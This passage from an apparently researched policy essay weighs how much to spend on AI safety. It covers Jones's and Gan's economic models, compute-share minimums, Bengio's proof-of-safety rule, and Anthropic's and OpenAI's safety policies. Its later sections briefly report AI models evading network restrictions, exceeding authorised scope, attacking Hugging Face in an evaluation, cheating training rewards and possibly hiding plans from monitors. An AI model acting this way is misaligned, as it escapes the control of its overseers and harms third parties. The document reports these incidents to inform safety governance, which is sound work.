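His conclusion can still hold after the correction, but only under stronger assumptions. With everything else at the baseline, spending is worth its cost when the initial risk is above about 2.4%. At 5%, the lower of the two survey medians, the best share is 8.3% of GDP, the same share Jones found for a risk of 0.5%. Valuing one future generation also brings the best share back to a few percent. Extinction would kill eight billion people, not just 340 million Americans. If Americans valued foreigners' lives as much as their own, the first $1 billion would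 save a life for every $1.1 million.

The simulation uses the same model, so its average of 8.1% is probably much too high as well, and the best share should be zero in more than a third of the runs. Jones's opening estimate of 5% a year for twenty years doesn't have this problem, although it assumes the spending is completely effective.

### What a dollar achieves

The most important unknown is how much risk a dollar of safety work removes. Jones's July 2025 slides list the evidence on this as an open question. His range for ξ, from 0% to 99%, isn't based on data, which would be hard to find because nobody has spent a year's GDP on AI safety.

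A commenter on the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, which discusses Jones's paper, also asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The commenter noted that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might do net harm. Jones's ranges exclude that possibility because ξ is never negative.

ξ measures only the effect of spending a full year's GDP, so even a perfect estimate of it would not settle how much to spend. On Jones's curve, the first $1 billion reduces risk hardly more than the thousandth billion does. Cotton-Barratt's work on diminishing returns suggests that early spending should achieve far more than later spending. Suppose instead that each doubling of total spending, from $1 billion up to a year's GDP, removes the same amount of risk, and that a year's GDP still reduces the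 risk from 1% to 0.75%. Going from $1 billion to $2 billion then saves about 57,000 American lives on average, compared with 38 on Jones's curve. If each life is valued at $7.5 million, the best total is roughly $600 billion over ten years, or 0.2% of GDP a year.

So two curves that agree about the effect of spending a year's GDP can imply optimal spending of 0.2% and of zero. Today's decisions depend on the effect of the first few billion dollars, and researchers have at least some chance of learning about that from the work they are already doing.

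### Present spending

There is no good figure for global spending on AI safety. According to the forum post's title, it should be more than a thousand times higher. A rough calculation gives a gap of similar size. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 1,100 full-time workers. Assuming each costs $500,000 a year including compute, the total is $550 million a year. One percent of US GDP is over $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026), more than 560 times as much.

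A higher estimate starts from investment in AI. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York who discussed Jones's paper at a conference, puts that investment at about 1% of US GDP in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*. If 1% of it goes to safety, as in Hinton's figure of speech, safety spending is $3.1 billion, and 1% of GDP is still 100 times larger. A field this small could not use that much money soon, for the same reasons that a jump to a third of research budgets would be difficult. Jones's model has no limit on how quickly useful spending can grow.

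In his August slides, Jones says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year, on AI safety. That happens to be about a third of what the country invests in AI, which is similar to the minimum that Bengio and colleagues demand. But if AI investment doubled and the risk stayed the same, their minimum would double and Jones's figure would not change.

Governments may not be willing to pay as much as Jones's calculation supports. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, examined US spending on deflecting asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She estimates that about $3 billion of spending reduced the chance of a strike that wipes out the US population by 0.0012 percentage points over ten years. This implies valuing each American life at around $0.75 million, a tenth of the figure Jones uses. Yet asteroid defence is popular, and only 9% of Americans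 in a 2023 survey thought NASA shouldn't do it.

Chevalier suggests several explanations. People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Countries can also leave asteroid deflection to others, since it protects everybody. Covid was different because people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves. She expects free riding to be worse for AI, where a country that ignores the risk also gains economically. These explanations don't make Jones's calculation wrong as advice, but the $10 million a government spends to save one of its own citizens is a poor predictor of what it will spend to save everyone.

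### AI development as a cause of the risk

Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and takes the risk as given. Lashkari asked whether society can choose safety spending separately from how intensively it develops AI, since most of the measures that Bengio and colleagues propose would also affect development. For example, requiring safety tests before release costs some money, but delaying products may cost much more.

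In an earlier paper, from 2024, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for growth of 10% a year. The answer was 33% under one common description of people's preferences, and 2% or less under more risk-averse ones. If AI also halved the death rate by curing diseases, even quite risk-averse people should accept 25%. Neither paper lets society choose the pace of AI and the safety budget together.

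Capabilities effort can still affect Jones's answer if it changes the risk or the date. In the table of his results, raising the initial risk from 0.5% to 1% almost doubles the best spending, but raising it from 1% to 2% increases it by only about half. If the risk were proportional to capabilities effort, a ratio rule would be nearly right in the first range and would demand too much in the second. (The correction for ten years of costs moves these ranges to higher risks without changing the pattern.)

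*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) offers an explanation of where the risk comes from, using a model of competing firms that each divide their resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the risk on one side of a cutoff and lowers it on the other. If firms compete this way, a government might achieve less by spending Jones's 1% of GDP on safety research than by changing the firms' incentives. Jones himself told Gilson that the laboratories are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each races because the others will race anyway, and he has suggested taxing AI chips to pay for safety research.

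### Why richer societies may spend a larger share

Jones's model covers a single danger and a single decision. Growth models describe a society over many years, and in some of them the best share of resources to spend on safety rises as people get richer.

The reason is that extra consumption matters less to people who already have a lot of it, while extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. Jones argued in 2016 that life becomes more valuable as societies grow richer, so it may be best to slow or even stop the development of dangerous technologies.

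Whether the *share* of income spent on safety rises depends on how fast the value of life grows compared with income. In Jones's 2025 model, the value of life grows roughly with the square of income. If income per person doubled from $86,000 to $172,000, the value of a life would rise from $10 million to $40 million, or from 116 years' income to 233, and people would give up a larger share of their income for the same reduction in risk. But Lashkari cites studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the value of life by only 0.5% to 1%. At the lower figure, the same doubling would raise the value of a life to about $14 million, or 82 years' income, and the share would tend to fall. These studies therefore give little support to a rising share, although they concern ordinary risks to individuals, not extinction.

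Aschenbrenner (2020), in *Existential risk and growth*, built the idea into a model of a whole economy. In the model, risk rises as people invent dangerous technologies, then falls once they are rich enough to pay for safety. He suggests that we may be living in a "time of perils" between these two stages. He also argues that a constant safety share keeps the risk constant only in the special case where the size of the economy has no effect on the risk.

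A simple formula (not Jones's) shows when spending a fixed share of the economy on safety keeps risk constant. Let the hazard, meaning the chance of catastrophe per year, be proportional to Cᵃ/Sᵇ, where C is the output of the rest of the economy and S is safety spending. If the economy grows tenfold and safety keeps the same share, the hazard changes by a factor of 10 to the power a − b. It rises by 58% if a = 1 and b = 0.8, and falls by 37% if a = 0.8 and b = 1. It stays the same only if a equals b.

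When safety spending rises along with technology in these models, part of the increase comes from wealth, so the pattern alone doesn't show that safety spending should follow technology. If AI made people richer without becoming more dangerous, they might still want to spend a larger share on safety, because they would have more to lose and less use for the money.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that faster technological progress can lower the total risk if dangerous technologies already exist, because it brings safety technologies sooner and makes people willing to pay for them sooner. An earlier version of their paper adds that a faster-growing society spends less time at each level of technology. With a hazard of 0.1% a year, cutting the time at one level from fifty years to twenty-five lowers the risk from about 4.9% to about 2.5%. That earlier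 result assumes that the whole economy accelerates, including safety work, so it offers little reassurance if AI capabilities speed up and safety research doesn't. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also make an exception for cases in which the acceleration directly adds to the risk.

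## Li Gan's model of dividing a laboratory's compute

Jones takes the pace of AI progress as given and asks how much to spend on safety. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a regulator who chooses both the pace and the safety effort at a laboratory where capabilities research, safety research and customers all use the same supply of chips. The regulator tries to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible without leaving customers too much worse off or letting a rival overtake the laboratory.

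The model comes from a single-author working paper. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and reports checking all of its output. The risk figures are assumptions, mostly taken from a worked example that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, so the percentages below are results of those assumptions, not forecasts.

### Capability, knowledge and danger

The laboratory divides all its compute among capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i). The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. In the model's full-speed case, the laboratory gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and the takeoff period lasts 18 months.

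Capability F rises from 0 to 1 over that period, at a speed of

φ(F) × √(x × K).

K is the laboratory's total compute, which doubles every six months. φ(F) is the productivity of capability research, which rises tenfold because better models help to build their successors. Because of the square root, halving x slows research to 71% of the speed it would otherwise have at the same capability and date. Halving x delays the endpoint by only 4.1 months, because the slower laboratory has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages.

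Safety knowledge S grows each month by

σ × [½ + ½ × √(s/5%)],

where σ is 0.086 in the baseline. The unit of knowledge is its effect on danger. Whenever S rises by about 0.69, the danger at every later moment halves. With 5% of compute in safety research, that takes about eight months.

The hazard, or chance of catastrophe per month, is

[h(F) + k(F) × speed of capability growth] × e^(−S).

The catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control over AI. State risk, h, builds up with every month spent at a given capability, because a model in use has more chances to misbehave the longer it runs. Step risk, k, comes with each gain in capability, because training a stronger model is dangerous however long it takes. At full speed, each accounts for half of the total risk.

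The distinction between state risk and step risk matters to anyone who wants to slow down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one stage of development has a state risk of 1% a month and a step risk of 3%. A laboratory that passes through the stage in two months runs a total risk of about 5%, while one that takes four months runs a risk of about 7%. The slower laboratory is safer at this stage only if it has learned enough to cut both risks by more than two sevenths. In Gan's model, it may well have learned that much, and what it learns also lowers its risk at every later stage.

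In this model, each additional unit of knowledge removes the same fraction of the remaining danger, so the laboratory never fully solves the safety problem and can never stop working on it.

### Share or amount

The equation for safety knowledge uses safety's share of compute, not the amount. At full speed, the laboratory has eight times as many chips at the end of the takeoff period as at the start, so a constant 5% share also gives safety eight times as many chips. Yet the researchers learn no faster at the end than at the beginning.

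If the laboratory instead freezes its safety compute at the starting amount, much as OpenAI's 2023 pledge would have done, safety's share falls from 5% to about 0.6% by month 18. By the formula, learning has then slowed to 68% of its original speed, even though the safety team still has the same chips. The model's assumptions therefore favour a share rule from the outset, so its results can't be used as evidence for one.

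The assumption is somewhat plausible if safety researchers have to run experiments on the newest models. If those models take more compute to train and run every year, a team needs a constant share just to keep doing the same number of experiments. The assumption is less plausible for theory, or for findings that researchers can get from small models.

Gan also tests a variant in which learning depends partly on the amount of compute safety gets, as well as its share. The part of learning that uses compute then rises with the square root of the laboratory's total compute as well as with safety's share. In this variant, a laboratory that froze its safety compute would keep learning at its original speed, so it would no longer need a constant share to keep up. A constant share would make learning nearly twice as fast by month 18. The chance of catastrophe drops from 75% to 59% at full speed,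 and from 58% to 35% with 14.5% of compute in safety. The model's estimate of the risk therefore changes by more than 15 percentage points depending on whether extra chips help safety researchers even when the rest of the laboratory grows just as fast, which nobody has measured.

The other half of the learning needs no dedicated compute. Gan's example is what a laboratory learns from studying models that customers already use. Under the formula, a laboratory that gave safety research no chips would still cut the danger at a given capability by more than half in 18 months. This makes time more valuable relative to chips. Tripling safety's share of compute from 5% to 15%, for example, speeds up learning by only about 37%.

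### How much safety customers can pay for

In the main case, the regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Services also have diminishing returns to compute, so cutting customers' compute by about 22% causes only that 11.5% loss. Their share of the laboratory's compute falls from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every new capability arrives on the same date as before.

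With these shares held constant, the chance of catastrophe falls from the 75% assumed at full speed to 57.7%. If the assumed chance is 25%, it falls to 16.3%. Gan treats 75% as the high end of the range, and the comparisons between rules barely depend on it because knowledge reduces danger proportionally, whatever its initial level.

They depend more on σ, which also comes from a judgment. The AI Futures Project guessed that a good system of risk assessment could cut the chance of takeover from 75% to 40%. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues, and calculates how productive that research would have to be to produce it. This reading is generous because the AI Futures Project was describing a whole regulatory regime.

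Safety gets 14.8% when the regulator allows an 11.5% loss of services, and it would get more if the regulator allowed a larger loss. The figure is therefore not an estimate of how much safety work the problem needs. Bengio and colleagues ask for a third of research budgets to go to safety. If that share applied to research compute and capability research kept its 50% of all compute, safety and customers would each get 25%. Customers would then lose about 25% of their services (a calculation from the model, not one in the paper). At a loss of 34.5%, safety gets about 31% of all compute and the chance of catastrophe falls to 41%.

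The regulator also forbids delaying any capability by more than 12 months, the assumed time a rival needs to catch up. In the cases with consistent assumptions about what follows the takeoff period, no rule reported in the paper delays a capability by more than 5.5 months. In those cases, the loss to customers therefore always limits safety effort before the deadline does.

### Early or late

For the same loss to customers, the laboratory can do much better by changing the shares over time. The best rule with one change puts 25.8% of compute into safety until capability has covered 30% of the distance, then goes back to 5%. This lowers the chance of catastrophe to 52.1%. A twelve-stage rule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety lowers it to 51.0%.

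"Early" covers most of the takeoff period, because capability accelerates towards the end. The equations put the laboratory at 30% of the distance in month 12 and at the halfway point only in month 15. Three quarters of the full-speed danger falls in the last three months, when the twelve-stage rule sets safety research at its minimum of 5%.

Safety research does more good early in Li Gan's model, because knowledge gained in month 2 protects against nearly all the danger, while anything learned in month 17 has only one month left in which to protect anyone. Customers also lose less when the laboratory diverts chips early, because it has fewer of them and its models are worse. Learning depends on the share of compute used, and a third of compute is far fewer chips in month 2 than in month 17.

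Toby Ord's nearsightedness argument favors later safety work, since early researchers may study the wrong problems. Gan's baseline assumes that a month of safety work is equally productive whenever it is done. The best ratio of safety compute to customer compute would rise over time only if productivity grew more than 3.16-fold during the takeoff period, which could easily happen if the later models do most of the safety research themselves. Gan's model also leaves out continuing safety work, such as Anthropic's monitoring of its AI agents. A laboratory that cut its whole safety effort to 5% in month 15 might have to switch off the monitors when it needed them most.

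### Taking the compute from capability research

The regulator can also take the extra safety compute from capability research. Moving one percentage point of compute this way delays the endpoint by about three days. In the main case, this removes 25% more danger than taking the same compute from customers, because safety knowledge has more time to grow before each new capability arrives.

The amount of services lost to a delay depends on how much compute customers can use after the endpoint, when Gan assumes the laboratory no longer needs capability research. If customers can use all the compute this frees, their share jumps from 45% to 95%, so each month of delay loses a lot of services. Taking compute from customers then removes about a third more danger per unit of services lost than taking it from capability research. If customers can't use the extra compute, for example because the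 chips or data centres don't suit them, their share stays at 45% and delay loses much less. In that case, taking compute from capability research removes about a third more danger per unit of services lost. The two sources are equally good if customers can use 63.5% of compute at the end.

When customers can't use more than 45% of the compute, the best constant rule cuts capability research to 40.7% and gives safety 14.3%. Customers keep their 45% but wait a little longer for better models. The endpoint is about five weeks late, and the chance of catastrophe is 54.8%, three percentage points lower than when the compute for safety comes out of the customers' share.

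The extra safety compute should also come from capability research, whatever happens afterwards, if capability research starts with more than 64% of compute, because each percentage point then adds less speed. Gan concludes from Anthropic's accounts that the company should slow its capability work to free up compute for safety. But although at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending goes on things other than serving paying customers, not all of that is capability research, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

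The baseline answer, which takes the compute from customers, is also fragile because it assumes that the value of services grows with the square root of their quantity. Studies of demand for language models find that when the price falls by 1%, use rises by only slightly more than 1%, which suggests that the value of extra use falls off much faster than the model assumes. If so, taking many chips from customers hurts them badly, and taking them from capability research does less harm in every case. These are short-run estimates, and customers may find more uses in the long run, but the available evidence favours slowing capability research.

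The answer is the same once customers have given up about 30% of their services. Their remaining compute is then so valuable to them that the compute for further safety work should come partly from capability research, even if customers could use every freed chip.

The regulator's best choice also depends on how safety researchers learn and how productive they are. If nine tenths of learning needed no dedicated compute, extra months would help safety research a lot and extra chips very little, so the regulator should slow capability research in every case. This resembles Soares's argument about serial work, though his theorists need decades and the delays in this model last weeks. If safety research were less than about 16% as productive as in the baseline, slowing down would mostly prolong the exposure to state risk, and taking compute from customers would remove more danger.

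### Choosing a share before knowing the difficulty

A regulator would have to set a share without knowing how well safety research works. Gan invents 13 possibilities, which differ in how productive safety research is, whether its findings still apply to stronger models and whether it also advances capabilities, among other things. The regulator must pick one constant division of compute that customers can afford in all 13. The table shows some of them for the case in which customers can use all the freed compute. The chosen rule gives 50% to capability research, 14.5% to safety and 35.5% to customers. The last column compares it with the best constant rule for a regulator who knew which possibility was true.

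| How safety research turns out | Risk at full speed | Risk with 14.5% safety | Points lost by not knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% | 0 |
| A quarter as productive | 97.9% | 96.8% | 0 |
| Half as productive | 93.5% | 88.4% | 0 |
| One and a half times as productive | 51.1% | 30.7% | 0 |
| Knowledge loses half its value by the endpoint | 87.4% | 77.1% | 0 |
| Safety work also advances capabilities | 75.0% | 58.7% | 5.4 |

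The difficulty of the problem greatly changes the risk but doesn't change the best share of compute to give safety research. Customers lose the same amount however productive safety research is, so the regulator always knows in advance which shares the allowance permits, and it is always best to use the whole allowance for safety. Even with larger allowances, and when customers can't use the freed compute, the regulator never loses more than 0.28 points unless there is capability spillover.

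But this holds only because the regulator has already decided how much customers may lose. A regulator who still had to decide that would care a great deal about difficulty. An 11.5% loss of services raises safety by 20 percentage points if the research is one and a half times as productive as in the baseline, but by only about one point if it is a quarter as productive. In the second case, the only sensible response may be to give up far more services or stop capability research altogether.

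Both sides of the comparison use constant shares, so the zeros also don't show that a constant share is as good as a changing one. In the baseline, holding the share constant is nearly seven points worse than doing the safety work early.

Capability spillover is the exception. In Gan's version, five extra units of safety compute speed up capability research as much as one unit of capability compute. With safety at 14.5% of compute, capability research runs about 2% faster and the endpoint comes around six days sooner (calculated from the equations). Risk rises only 0.6 points above the baseline.

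Most of the 5.4 points come from a missed chance to put more compute into safety. The spillover gives customers better models sooner, which makes up for some of the services they lost. A regulator who knew about it could put more compute into safety with the same net loss to customers. A regulator who didn't know has to choose a share that stays within the allowance without any spillover, so part of the allowance goes unused. Carey wanted safety researchers to worry less about spillover, and a spillover this small gives them little reason to worry more. A technique that suddenly made models much more capable would give them more reason, but none of the 13 possibilities includes one.

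### Minimum shares as policy

In the August post that supplied Gan's risk figures, the AI Futures Project also suggests that, once AI can fully automate software engineering, American companies should spend at least 70% of their compute on serving outside customers and at least 25% on safety research. That leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The safety minimum would start at about 5% of compute, low enough that companies would do little damage even if they spent all of that compute on capabilities. Regulators would raise the minimum once they had worked out how to enforce it.

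The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the results and nearly all the code from that 25% of their compute, or donate the compute to outside non-profits. This is meant to avoid arguments about which research counts as safety, since a company that used the compute for capability research would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. Auditors could approve exceptions, such as for code that reveals a model's design.

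This is a clever way around the labelling problem, but it may make the research worse. Companies won't want to use their best unreleased code in experiments they have to publish, so they may study older systems that resemble the dangerous ones less. The proposal concedes this and offers an alternative, in which auditors estimate how much the safety work has advanced capabilities and adjust the minimum accordingly.

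The minimum for customers also has loopholes. A company could sell compute to an outside firm that uses it to generate training data, and then buy the data. It could also train on its customers' conversations. Companies would have to agree not to do either.

Gan's equations can be used to roughly estimate the effect of the full minimums. With constant shares of 5% for capability research, 25% for safety and 70% for customers, the endpoint arrives about 15 months late, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 12%. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, the same rate of spillover as in the table. With that spillover, the delay is about 10 months and the chance of catastrophe about 19%. Neither source gives these figures, and they rely on applying the formulas to shares far from the original ones. Most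 of the improvement over the 51% from early safety work comes from slowing capability research. Customers would have more compute during the takeoff period but would wait much longer for the best models, a loss far greater than Gan's 11.5%.

Dean and Larsen's cap on capability research sets no minimum for safety research. Of the 46 percentage points of compute it frees in their example, 32 go to customers, 7 to classifiers that monitor for misuse and 7 to other research, including safety. A company could instead give all 46 to customers and do no more safety research than before. Gan's model implies that this would still help somewhat, because half of the learning needs only time.

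Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or Plan S.

Dean and Larsen want companies to publish descriptions of perhaps 30 of the projects they classify as non-capabilities research, drawn at random with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. The disclosures would first appear in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and should later move to financial reports or another channel with real penalties for false statements. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even limits that don't mention compute need such disclosures, because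 a company could break those limits on chips that nobody monitors.

### Objections to a fixed percentage

The AI Futures Project itself thinks that giving capability research a constant percentage of compute slows AI at the wrong time. Most of the delay comes while systems are still fairly weak, but its staff would prefer the extra months near the end, when the danger is greatest and the AIs are good enough to help with alignment. The equations also show most of the delay coming early. With capability research at 5% of compute, capability grows at 32% of full speed at first and 76% by the endpoint.

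Gan's results nevertheless favour early cuts. The best rules for cutting capability research make most of their cuts at the start, because an early delay gives safety knowledge more time to grow before every later stage. The disagreement is about how much more safety researchers can learn in a month with strong models than with weak ones. In Gan's baseline they learn no more, which seems too pessimistic. If a month near the endpoint were worth ten earlier ones, the AI Futures Project would probably be right.

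China could also catch up. The AI Futures Project thinks China is 4 to 8 months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, or 13 to 14 if it couldn't follow the US closely. It concludes that limits on compute would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it. The 15-month delay calculated above would be too long by either estimate.

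Somebody also has to impose a minimum share. The AI Futures Project says the US government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation, although it admits that some of its proposals may need Congress. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, supports making such plans concrete but complains that "no one knows" what pacing means and that many of the proposed mechanisms are flawed. He expects governments to try it anyway and worries that they will choose a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one.

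In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose a threshold instead of a share set in advance. They want the government to define the point at which automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous, and to encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work only if the companies pass it. They aren't sure that the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulate badly. But if Gan's assumptions are roughly right and the threshold were halfway to the endpoint, companies would start shifting compute in month 15, just when the extra safety work under the best customer-funded rule would have finished.

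## Rules that require proof of safety instead of a level of effort

In December 2023, Bengio (2023) proposed to a US Senate forum, in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, that anyone who intends to build AI capable enough to be catastrophically dangerous should have to demonstrate that the system will be safe before fully training or deploying it. Unlike the call he had co-written less than two months earlier to spend a third of AI R&D budgets on safety, this rule doesn't set a level of spending. A company that had spent $10 billion on safety without finding convincing evidence would still have to wait.

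Bengio cared a lot about who has to produce the evidence. Suppose nobody knows whether a new model can hide its plans from its monitors. The company can release the model if the government has to prove danger, but if the company has to prove safety, it must wait until someone shows that the model can't hide its plans. Having to wait gives the company a strong reason to pay for the research, so Bengio expected his rule to "greatly incentivize companies to invest" in alignment and safety.

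### Does proof make a spending minimum unnecessary?

A small model, which is not Bengio's, shows how much safety work a company might choose to do under such a rule. Suppose the proof takes 1,200 researcher-months, which any number of people can share. Recruiting or retraining each researcher costs $1 million, and every month of delay costs the company $300 million. With n researchers the delay is 1,200/n months, so the company minimises

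n + 300 × 1,200/n,

in millions of dollars. (Wages don't affect the choice, because the total amount of work is the same.) The best n is the square root of 300 × 1,200, or 600.

| Situation | Safety researchers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 600 | 2 months |
| The proof takes four times as much work | 1,200 | 4 months |
| Delay costs four times as much | 1,200 | 1 month |
| The company sees one chance in four of enforcement | 300 | 4 months, if the rule is enforced |

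Under a result rule, safety effort rises with the difficulty of the problem, as the difficulty rule requires, but also with the commercial value of the model, which probably grows with capability. Safety staff can therefore grow alongside capabilities staff without anyone choosing a ratio. The last row shows how much safety effort depends on companies believing in the rule.

The incentive is weaker for research that every company can use, since each would prefer that another company pay for it. Bengio's second recommendation was to advance alignment research urgently, and he suggested that governments fund several non-profit laboratories to do it. One of his reasons was that regulation probably won't stop every dangerous system, so people may need well-aligned AI to defend themselves.

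His two demands therefore complement each other. Minimum spending builds knowledge, and the proof requirement determines whether that knowledge is good enough to proceed. They would conflict only if a company could offer spending in place of proof. The AI Futures Project also combines the two approaches. Gan reports that it proposes a monthly ceiling on risk as well as minimum shares of compute.

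### Anthropic's capability thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. According to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced its ability to comply with the safety procedures. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies conditions for halting development as one of the features of company policies.

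Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in February, keeps thresholds but changes what they require. One threshold is a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Another is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At each threshold, a developer should make a "strong argument" that it has contained the risk. This is now a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic no longer commits to following it if other developers don't. Anthropic argues that if one company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose their ability to do safety research.

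Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it has a strong safety argument, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safeguards are as good as theirs. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has such a model but can't make the argument, which is also when a pause would hurt Anthropic most.

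Anthropic (2026) clarified in an April update that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate, which means pausing is optional. It has since delayed pretraining new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Anthropic said the delay had nothing to do with any security incident.

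Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever bound itself. One commenter said employees had explicitly told them more than a dozen times that it had.

The new policy also changes the standard. The old one aimed to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable in absolute terms. Under the new one, Anthropic explains in regular Risk Reports whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and it may take into account the risk that other companies' models already pose. If that comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and an independent trust must approve the decision. This is closer to the next-dollar rule than to a fixed safety standard, because a model whose risk exceeds an absolute limit can still pass if its benefits are large enough.

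Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades in public, which it calls a "forcing function" for safety work that competes with commercial priorities. By April it had met its goal of launching several ambitious security research projects and had replaced it with more detailed goals for those projects. Launching a project is effort, so the company has partly replaced a commitment to results with goals for work. A senior official must also oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but the policy specifies no amount.

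### OpenAI's safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) discusses them as a way for AI developers to show that their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

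OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies the idea to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such training run on a frontier model. Ideally, the documentation would be as rigorous as a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because AI behaves in new ways at each level of capability.

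The fullest account of the guidelines is 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report. Under them, the developer has to argue that training won't reward bad behaviour, that the model can't escape its isolated environment, and that monitors will catch known kinds of misconduct. For example, staff and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the training run pauses automatically.

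Someone from another team then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. The case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. The executives in charge of the run are also accountable for the safety case, which counts in their performance reviews.

The dissenting report seems especially useful because it gives someone the job of finding reasons to stop. The vetoes may add less protection than they appear to. If three leaders each had an independent 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw, they would all miss it one time in eight. But they read the same documents and work for the same company, so they are likely to miss the same flaws.

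According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not a model's later use inside or outside the company.

OpenAI had already shown how a safety standard can determine how much effort a company makes. In August it paused reinforcement learning on its latest deployment models for two weeks, and held back its largest planned run for longer, while it improved its safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays". Where models were monitored, the monitoring added about 20% to the compute needed to run them.

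If a laboratory uses 30 of its 100 units of compute for monitored inference, and the monitors use another 6, then running twice as many agents raises the monitors' compute to 12 units. Here, a rule that requires proof of safety works much like one that ties safety effort to capabilities effort by a fixed ratio. But doubling the number of agents gives no similar reason to expect that inventing a better monitor will take twice as much work.

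Much of the cost of requiring proof of safety doesn't appear in a safety budget. After a model in training got around its network restrictions in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. For the imaginary laboratory with a $9 billion research budget, 11 completely idle days would cost about $270 million, three times the $90 million it spends on safety in a year.

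### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the decision as an example of holding back a model when meeting the company's safety standards requires more time.

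A spending rule would not have stopped this release. If OpenAI had given a third of its research budget to safety that year, it would have met Bengio and colleagues' minimum, and the model would still have exceeded its permissions. Under a result rule, the amount spent is irrelevant. The decision shows that a company will sometimes give up a planned product because of test results, even when competition is fierce.

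It is weaker evidence that a company *must* do so, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and outsiders can't easily tell whether OpenAI had fixed the underlying problem or produced a version that happened to do better on the tests. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of passing by luck. If a company submits five such versions and the results are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. A good rule would therefore require the company to explain why the first version failed. OpenAI's September guidelines do call for experiments to find the causes of serious misbehaviour.

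A rule that applies only at release can also take effect too late. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal evaluation, so holding back the public version would not have helped. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) partly addresses this by requiring adequate safeguards before deployment for systems with High capability, and during development as well for those with Critical capability. Bengio's rule applies earlier, before full training. Since a system can't be tested before it exists, he suggests using training compute as a rough indicator of which systems might be dangerous.

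### The EU Code and the White House Accord

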